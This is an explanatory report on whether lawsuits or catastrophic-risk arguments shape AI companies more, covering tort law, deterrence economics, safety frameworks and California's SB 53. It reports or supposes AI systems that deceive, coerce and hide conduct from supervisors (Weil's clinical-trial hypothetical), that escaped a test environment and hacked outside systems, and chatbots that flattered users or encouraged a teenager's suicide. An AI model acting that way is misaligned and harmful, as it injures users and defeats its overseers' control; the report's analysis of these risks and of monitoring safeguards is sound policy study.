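# Whether child-safety and copyright lawsuits shape AI companies more than catastrophic-risk arguments do

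## The lawsuits, the law behind them and what is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies face two main kinds of lawsuits. Families and state governments have sued over chatbots that allegedly harmed young users, and writers, publishers and record labels have sued over the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. Researchers, the companies' own employees and some legislators also warn the companies that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. People who follow the industry disagree about whether the lawsuits or these warnings have changed it more.

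Lawsuits and catastrophic-risk arguments could change three outcomes: model behavior, training data and safety investment. Model behavior covers what a chatbot will discuss with a 14-year-old, when it ends a conversation, and whether the app checks a user's age. Training data covers which works a company copies, where it gets them and whether it pays for them. Safety investment covers the staff and computing power a company gives to testing and safeguards, and the models it delays or withholds because of test results. These outcomes need separate answers because a lawsuit may affect one and not the others. For example, a copyright suit has no obvious bearing on how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager.

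### Who sues, and for what

Private plaintiffs say a chatbot injured them or contributed to the death of a relative. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced dozens of private suits by October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the injury cases in February.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, joined in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI. Eight more states followed on October 14, and Oregon in November. The count overstates how many governments reached the same view on their own. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report, the eight states coordinated their October suits, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. (A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and its contents are allegations until the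 defendant admits them or the plaintiff proves them.)

Plaintiffs usually want money, and many also want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Oregon wants both stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

Copyright owners have filed even more lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 cases as of August 29, 2026, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new ones that month. The plaintiffs in Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) include authors, record labels, newsrooms, academic publishers and Disney. Under the federal statute, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, a court can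 award money, forbid further copying, impound disputed copies during the case and order their destruction at the end. It can also order the destruction of "masters" and other articles that make infringing copies possible. A plaintiff could argue that a trained model is such an article, so a company that loses might in principle have to give up a model as well as money.

### The legal theories

The injury suits rest mostly on tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Plaintiffs do not need an AI statute to use it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort liability applies by default unless a law removes it, and that no US law removes it for software.

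Product liability is legal responsibility for injuries caused by a product's defective design or missing warnings. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that the central question is whether the product is defective, not whether the company behaved well. Lawyers call this strict liability. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates it with its most severe form, the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. Someone suing over a chatbot has a harder task than plaintiffs in those cases, because they must still prove a defect.

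A plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The plaintiff can argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user says, including his belief that strangers are following him, might be defective under either test. If a company knows that its safeguards weaken in very long conversations and never tells parents, a parent could sue for failure to warn even if the design itself was sound.

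Negligence, by contrast, concerns the company's conduct. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who aren't customers. A company that released a chatbot without testing its replies to suicidal users would be exposed to a negligence claim. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) likewise ties negligence to testing and monitoring, and design defects to guardrails and the way the product interacts with people. Under any of these theories, the plaintiff must also show that the chatbot caused the injury, which is difficult when the victim was already unwell.

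A consumer-protection claim alleges that a business deceived the public or traded unfairly. State attorneys general often bring such claims, and they usually do not have to show that the deception injured a particular person. In the October complaints, the states challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. If the company knew that ChatGPT was unsafe for a 13-year-old, the rating itself was deceptive. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, so a promise about safety spending can be used as evidence in a consumer case.

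Copyright suits turn largely on fair use, the US defense that permits some copying without permission. The statute, which SUNY Oneonta's *Fair Use* reproduces, lists four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the copier used, relative to the whole;
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

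If a company copies an entire novel to train a chatbot that it sells, the use is commercial, although the company will say that training a model serves a different purpose from reading a story. The novel is creative, and courts protect creative works more strongly than factual ones. The company has also copied the whole work. The market factor depends on whether the chatbot's output, or the loss of a license fee, costs the novelist income.

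No single factor decides fair use, and judges have tied their rulings closely to the facts of each case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge analyzed training separately from the storage of pirated books, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* stressed that its case did not concern generative AI.

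If the fair use defense fails, statutory damages make large-scale copying expensive. A copyright owner can claim $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any actual loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers assert 10.8 million works against OpenAI. That comes to $8.1 billion at $750 per work and $1.62 trillion at $150,000. These figures are not forecasts, because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, which could shrink the count a good deal, and a finding of fair use would reduce the damages to zero. Still, the range gives a defendant a strong reason to settle, even if it thinks it will probably win.

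### From complaint to judgment

A state can pressure a company before suing it. In September 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Such a subpoena gives a company a reason to change its product, since a fix may avert a lawsuit or soften its terms.

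Filing the complaint puts the company on notice. If another user comes to the same harm a month later, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. So a change can be worth making long before a judge weighs the evidence.

The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) sets out several such arguments for chatbot companies. They can argue that a chatbot is a service, to which product liability does not apply, or invoke the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from claims over what third parties post. If the judge agrees, most of the legal pressure ends there, subject to appeal. If the judge lets claims proceed, as a federal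 court in Florida did with several in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company faces discovery.

Discovery, when each side can compel documents and testimony from the other, may be the most uncomfortable stage of a lawsuit for an AI company. Plaintiffs look for internal emails, test results and safer designs that the company could have shipped. They use these to argue, "They didn't have to design it this way," which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) calls the most dangerous line in such trials. A company that has considered an obvious safeguard but not shipped it therefore has reason to ship it before a jury finds out. Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, which should ease any worry that the fix would look like a confession.

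After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but getting that far takes years. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to one judge in Manhattan, and the parties did not ask him to rule on fair use until September 2026, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI released many models in the meantime, so anyone looking for the litigation's effect has to rule out three years of other events.

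The remaining outcomes are settlement and trial. A settlement can include promises about the product as well as money, and a defendant that loses at trial may face damages, an injunction or both. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that the states are using a consumer-protection approach that won $942 million from Meta. Even a defendant that would eventually win can face intrusive discovery, damage to its reputation and the fear of an unpredictable jury. Chambers treats these pressures as a reason to settle in their own right. Much of a lawsuit's influence on a product may therefore come before any verdict, and in cases that never reach one.

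### Catastrophic risk and the routes its arguments take

Catastrophic risk, also called frontier risk, is the risk that the most capable AI models cause or enable very large harm, through misuse or by acting outside human control. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, someone steals an advanced system and uses it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the second, the system escapes control and pursues goals of its own. Loss of control is a wider term that covers any incident, even a small one, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not intend or could not promptly stop.

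Catastrophic risk is hard to argue in court because a tort plaintiff needs an injury, and the catastrophe has not happened. If it did, the damages could exceed what the company could pay, so the threat of a judgment would deter less than it should. An economic analysis by Chen et al. similarly finds that extreme risks make full liability impractical and that regulation limiting those risks can perform better.

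The warnings mostly reach companies by other routes. Employees run the tests, and they can object, go public or resign. Outside researchers publish findings about what models can do, though *Catastrophic Liability* describes developers' own practices as often highly opaque. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. Legislators write bills. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but these figures include bills on deepfakes and biased decision-making systems as well as rogue AI.

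The available evidence is skewed toward lawsuits because they are easier to document than arguments made inside a company. A lawsuit leaves a court record with a date, a list of demands and sometimes sworn testimony, while a researcher who persuades a colleague to delay a model may leave no public trace.

Lawsuits are also starting to raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Iowa's October complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California sued the company in November over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that it tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

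### Four tests of cause

A company that changes its product after a lawsuit may have done so for some other reason. Four questions help to find out.

- Did the change follow the suit? A safeguard that engineers finished before the filing cannot have come from that suit, though it may have come from an earlier one, or from the expectation of being sued.
- What reason did the company give? Internal documents and testimony are better evidence than press statements. OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to protections it had already built and to its work with experts. That may be accurate, but a defendant has an obvious motive not to credit the people suing it.
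- Did rivals that nobody had sued do the same? If they did, the cause may lie in something that affected the whole industry. It is also possible that the rivals read the complaint and acted to avoid being next, so it matters how closely their changes match what the plaintiffs demanded.
- Could a new law, a regulator or press coverage explain it? In October 2025 California's attorney general announced concessions from OpenAI, among them that safety would be a priority. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) credits an investigation and long negotiations over the company's restructuring.

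Timing alone can be badly misleading about whether a lawsuit caused a company to change. In an invented example, a family sues a company called Larch over its companion chatbot in March, and Larch begins checking users' ages in May. Larch's planning documents show that engineers started on the age check the previous November, after a newspaper investigation. A state law requiring such checks takes effect in June, and two rivals that nobody has sued introduce theirs in April and May. Larch would almost certainly have added the age check without the suit.

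Suppose that Larch also launched an alert in May that tells parents when a child mentions suicide. The alert does not appear in any planning document from before the suit. The new law does not require it, neither rival offers it, and the family asked for exactly this feature in its complaint. The suit is the best explanation for the alert. Someone who went only by the dates would credit the lawsuit with both changes, and someone who read only the November plans would not credit it with either.

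## The case that lawsuits change AI companies more than warnings of catastrophe do

Bereaved parents, their lawyers, state attorneys general and some scholars of tort law think companies change their products when harm starts to cost them money. Few of them compare lawsuits directly with warnings about catastrophe, but their argument implies that lawsuits have more effect. A company can agree with a warning and change nothing, but it loses by default if it ignores a lawsuit.

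### How a suit puts pressure on a company

A person who sues usually needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant allegedly caused. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's lawyers allege that the chatbot convinced Mathias that life was suffering and death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that filed the case jointly with the Social Media Victims Law Center, published a statement by the father. Habib accepts that AI will help cure cancer and raise productivity, but says none of this happens in a chat with a teenager. "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" he asks. OpenAI now has to respond to his complaint in court.

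By contrast, a catastrophe that has not happened has no injured victim who can sue. State attorneys general can sue without one, and they did mention rogue AI agents in their October complaints against OpenAI, but mostly to support the charge that the company had misled the public about safety.

A suit also gives a company a financial reason to reconsider a design choice. The Social Media Victims Law Center says it uses product liability to force companies to make safety central to their economic analysis. A chatbot's flattery may seem useful to a company if it keeps people talking. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states treat flattery and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated its users. If a jury might award damages for that, the company has to weigh those damages against the extra use. Supporters of this view can point to Character.AI, which ended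 open-ended chats for minors after families sued, and to Anthropic's settlement with authors in *Bartz*.

Lawsuits also carry the risk that discovery will show a jury what the company knew. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) concludes that safety spending is "now a litigation posture, not just an ethics discussion", because a company with a record of careful testing will be better placed at trial. If that is right, lawsuits may lead companies to fund some safety work. But the tests that help a company in a suicide case cover conversations with distressed users, and would reveal little about whether a model can help make a weapon.

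Finally, other firms may change their behavior to avoid similar suits. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled with the states over teenagers' use of social media. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that the deal put AI developers "on notice" that they would not get five to seven years to work out how to treat young users. Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School said in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) that AI companies that test the limits as social media companies did could face a bill in the trillions. These were predictions, but seven weeks later the eight states sued OpenAI with claims that closely resembled those against Meta.

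### The economics of deterrence

The economic version of the argument starts from a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a selfish reason to make the same comparison.

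Suppose a chatbot company could add a system that detects conversations about self-harm and passes them to trained staff. The system costs $6 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a death from 30% to 10%. If a jury would award $50 million for a death, the system prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year (20% of $50 million), which is more than it costs, so the company should add it. Without the threat of a suit, the $6 million would prevent a loss that falls entirely on other people.

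Liability does not always work this well. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- Does the company know more about the risk than a regulator does? AI developers can study their own models and users' conversations, which favors liability.
- Can the company pay for the harm in full? A large AI company can pay for one death, and probably for hundreds.
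- Will the victims sue? Parents who find a saved conversation on their child's phone may well do so. Other families may never learn that a chatbot was involved.
- How much does each system cost to run? Courts act only when someone alleges harm, while a regulator has to supervise companies that may never hurt anyone. On the other hand, a complex product case is expensive for both sides.

Harm to young chatbot users meets these conditions fairly well. A catastrophe clearly fails the condition that the defendant can pay for the damage, and an extreme one might leave nobody to sue.

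### When the loss exceeds everything the company owns

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modeled how this weakens accident prevention. A company can lose no more than its assets, so it has too little reason to prevent losses larger than that.

Suppose the chatbot company has assets of $50 billion and is about to release a powerful new model with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. For $300 million, the company could add controls that halve the chance to 0.1%. The controls are clearly justified under the Hand formula, since they prevent an expected loss of $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion). But the company itself can lose only $50 billion, so the controls reduce its own expected loss by just $50 million. If it cared only about liability, it would leave them out. This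 would be true even if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, because the controls would then be worth $10 billion to society but still only $50 million to the company.

Insurance raises the amount a company can pay in damages, though not by enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover entirely or mostly. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but weakens them when insurers cannot. An insurer that could not tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one would have to charge both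 developers the same premium.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make other AI firms pay the damages that the responsible firm could not, with riskier firms owing larger shares. Together, the firms could cover a bigger disaster than any one of them could alone, but the scheme would be useless after a disaster that destroyed the courts or the whole industry.

### Weil's proposal

Weil thinks tort law should be the main way to govern advanced AI, but he accepts that it cannot do this in its present form. He proposes that courts make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms that "easily could have been much worse". These damages would be added to the money that compensates the victim.

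In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

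A company with $50 billion can pay $2 billion in punitive damages. If it expects such a case, the $300 million controls from the earlier example become worth buying, because halving the risk would cut the expected punitive damages by $1 billion.

Harms differ in how closely they are related to catastrophic risk, and Weil wants the damages to reflect this. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

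S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the company should expect to cause. E_P measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the company takes precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

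If the clinical-trial system also makes billing errors that cost another 100 people $100,000 each, C_T becomes $20 million. Preventing deception reduces the catastrophic risk a great deal (E_P = 1), while preventing billing errors hardly affects it (E_P = 0.2), so the average E_P is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $16.7 million in punitive damages, and each victim of a billing error about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the punitive damages give the company five times as much reason to prevent the deception as to prevent the billing errors.

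### Objections and Weil's replies

Courts restrict punitive damages in ways that rule out most of these awards. The defendant must normally have acted with malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Judges also distrust awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to ordinary damages would satisfy constitutional due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical-trial example is 200 to 1.

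Weil replies that the best reason for punitive damages is that ordinary damages sometimes deter too little, which can be true whether or not anyone acted with malice. "I think you should not expect this change to happen from courts," he told AXRP, noting that they had ignored a similar argument from more prestigious scholars. He puts more hope in legislatures. A statute could remove the malice requirement and warn companies in advance, which might also ease the due process problem. The expectation of liability would then give companies a reason to change before anyone won a case.

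Proving the link between a small harm and a large risk would also be difficult. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that suitable small harms may be hard to find and that the damages would be a very noisy signal. A company that owes $2 billion cannot tell from the amount which precaution would have reduced it. The paper argues instead for a government insurance program that charges each company according to its risk.

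Weil answers that every policy on AI risk, including a regulator's rules, depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Experts could help by estimating whether the system could have taken each route to catastrophe and how likely it was to do so. The estimates could be rough, as long as juries did not consistently err in one direction. This is a reasonable defense of relying on juries rather than regulators, but it does not make the risk any easier to estimate. If the jury in the clinical-trial case had put the risk at 0.002% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $20 million instead of $2 billion, and it is hard to see how today's tests could settle which figure was right.

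The most serious difficulty may be that a catastrophe could happen without a smaller accident first. If the company expects a near miss only half the time, the award must double to keep the expected payment at $2 billion. If the chance of a near miss is one in a hundred, the award must reach $200 billion, which the company in the example cannot pay. Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if companies expect few near misses. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says this is why the formula must give so much weight to the connection between the small accidents and the large risk.

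Some executives may not believe in the danger, so the threat of damages would not worry them. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Even a skeptical developer would then have to convince a cautious insurer to cover it. The proposal is a serious answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it needs new law, so it is not evidence that existing lawsuits deter catastrophes.

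### Tobacco and Meta

State attorneys general often cite their earlier victories. "We did it with the Tobacco Settlement in the 1990s," Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, said at the start of the Meta trial, in a statement published by the California Attorney General. In that 1998 settlement, the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing.

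The tobacco agreement is a discouraging precedent if speed matters. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, said in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) that it took four decades of litigation. Matthew Lawrence, another guest, added that some of the money went to things like police gymnasiums.

The Meta case is more recent and closer to AI. The states sued in 2023, and the trial began on August 18, 2026. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the company must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users, check users' ages and allow an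 independent auditor. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal after a hearing.

The lawsuit is clearly a large part of the reason for these detailed product changes. Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, said Meta settled to avoid a long trial and testimony by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. There was other pressure too. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, credited a pending California bill as well as the evidence emerging at trial.

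The settlement is also designed to push Meta's rivals into similar terms. Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that it will pay another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar payments and restrictions. In that case, Meta's daily limit would also fall to one hour and its nightly block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Google and TikTok can either pay about $5.3 billion and change their designs or risk a suit. Cooper doubted that the rivals would join voluntarily. A new state law could bind them instead, but the change would then be partly due to legislation.

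Critics think the settlement left Meta's core business intact. Infinite scroll remains, and teenagers still get the personalized feed unless they switch it off. Jain called the payment "a rounding error" for Meta. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) notes that the states had argued for penalties that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Meta case supports people who put more faith in lawsuits than in warnings, though the change took years. Facebook introduced the like button in 2009, and by 2013 researchers were writing about how it could harm adolescents. One of them, Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, told Harvard Gazette that if lawsuits are the template for regulating technology, the template failed, because nothing happened for so many years. But the researchers' warnings had even less visible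 effect during those years, and Meta agreed to hide like counts only after the states took it to trial.

Lawsuits over cigarettes and social media support this case only for harms of a certain kind. Those products allegedly injured large numbers of people through ordinary use, and the companies stayed in business long enough to be sued and to pay. Chatbot harms to teenagers fit that pattern well, but a sudden catastrophe would not, since there might be no earlier victims to sue and no solvent company left to pay damages.

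## The case that catastrophic-risk arguments do more

Many safety researchers, and some leaders and staff of AI companies, think concern about catastrophe has changed the companies more than lawsuits have. This concern was one reason people founded some of these companies. It also affects decisions that a bereaved family or a publisher has no reason to raise in court, such as how to guard a model that can break into well-protected computer systems. Liability law gives companies little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, so if they take costly precautions against one, they must have another reason.

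### Founders and staff who believe in the danger

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was working on AI's risks by 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces Anthropic's founding to the belief that developers can make the danger larger or smaller, depending on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

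A founder who believes AI could cause a catastrophe has a reason to pay for safety tests before anyone sues. Employees who share that belief can object or leave. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making models act as intended, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

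Trent thinks all this is marketing. That suspicion is reasonable, since a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. But it is hard to see how a researcher who resigns would benefit from the marketing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation, because investors can sue a company that hides a known risk, so Anthropic's lawyers would want the warning whatever the founders believed.

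Executives do not always act on sincere concern among their staff. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### From a test result to a required safeguard

Companies turn concern about catastrophic risk into rules through their safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of these frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. A mother filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first prominent suit over a teenager's death, only in October 2024, so suits over harm to young users cannot explain why the frameworks exist. Some copyright suits came before the frameworks, but they had nothing to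 do with testing whether a model could help make a weapon.

Supporters also think rules of this kind can take effect faster than courts or legislatures can act, because a framework can apply as soon as a test result arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

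OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

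GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to which OpenAI gave this rating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, explains how the company makes such decisions. OpenAI first runs tests that stand in for the real danger, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule that out. Because a high score is not conclusive, OpenAI then gathers more evidence, for example by asking human experts to attack the system or paying outsiders for longer tests, before making an overall judgment. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it may treat the model as though it has.

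An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In August OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and began applying the framework before it was sure. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the safeguards. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. Whenever Astra used tools inside the company, a monitoring system checked for signs that it was acting against its instructions and alerted staff who could stop it. Each Astra model had to pass behavioral tests before employees could use it widely as a coding agent, and OpenAI paused any work that did not comply. At release, the company extended the monitoring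 to outside customers' tool use, at "significant compute cost", and limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

Astra is strong evidence that catastrophic-risk arguments can change a company. OpenAI had defined the threshold before the model existed, and a test result led it to spend money on safeguards that no family or publisher had demanded. But the framework clearly explains only the second of two rounds of strict controls. According to the system card, OpenAI imposed the first because its models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the second because it found that Astra might be Critical.

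### Rivals that copy each other

Amodei argues that a company with good safety practices can get its competitors to adopt them too, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect.

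Amodei does not name the companies or the practices, so the recruiting story is hard to check. A public example came in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to admit embedded assessors (outside evaluators who work inside the company) and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the access OpenAI granted in November fell short of that promise.

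Competition can also weaken a commitment. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, partly because it expected competitors to continue.

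*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a wider pattern, in which some commitments "appear to have weakened over time, without clear justification". The study also scored the frameworks against a list of criteria, and a company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The median scores ranged from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for treating them.

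The revisions are probably the best argument against relying on voluntary frameworks. A company can rewrite its framework when the rules become burdensome, which Meta cannot do with its settlement with the states. Still, a rule that a company may later weaken can affect its decisions in the meantime, as OpenAI's did with Astra.

### Laws written around catastrophe

Legislation can make it harder for companies to abandon their promises. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill sponsored by groups worried about AI catastrophe. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and turned to a group of experts, who recommended relying more on disclosure. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on their report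 for a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. This definition excludes a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

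The law places its heaviest duties on developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons for any significant change within 30 days;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
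- protect employees who report catastrophic dangers.

The requirement to explain changes addresses quiet revisions, but a company may still weaken its framework if it gives a reason. The law also lets each company decide what to put in its framework.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to that incident. The law's sponsors had warned about loss of control for years, but OpenAI seems to have needed an incident of its own to change its position.

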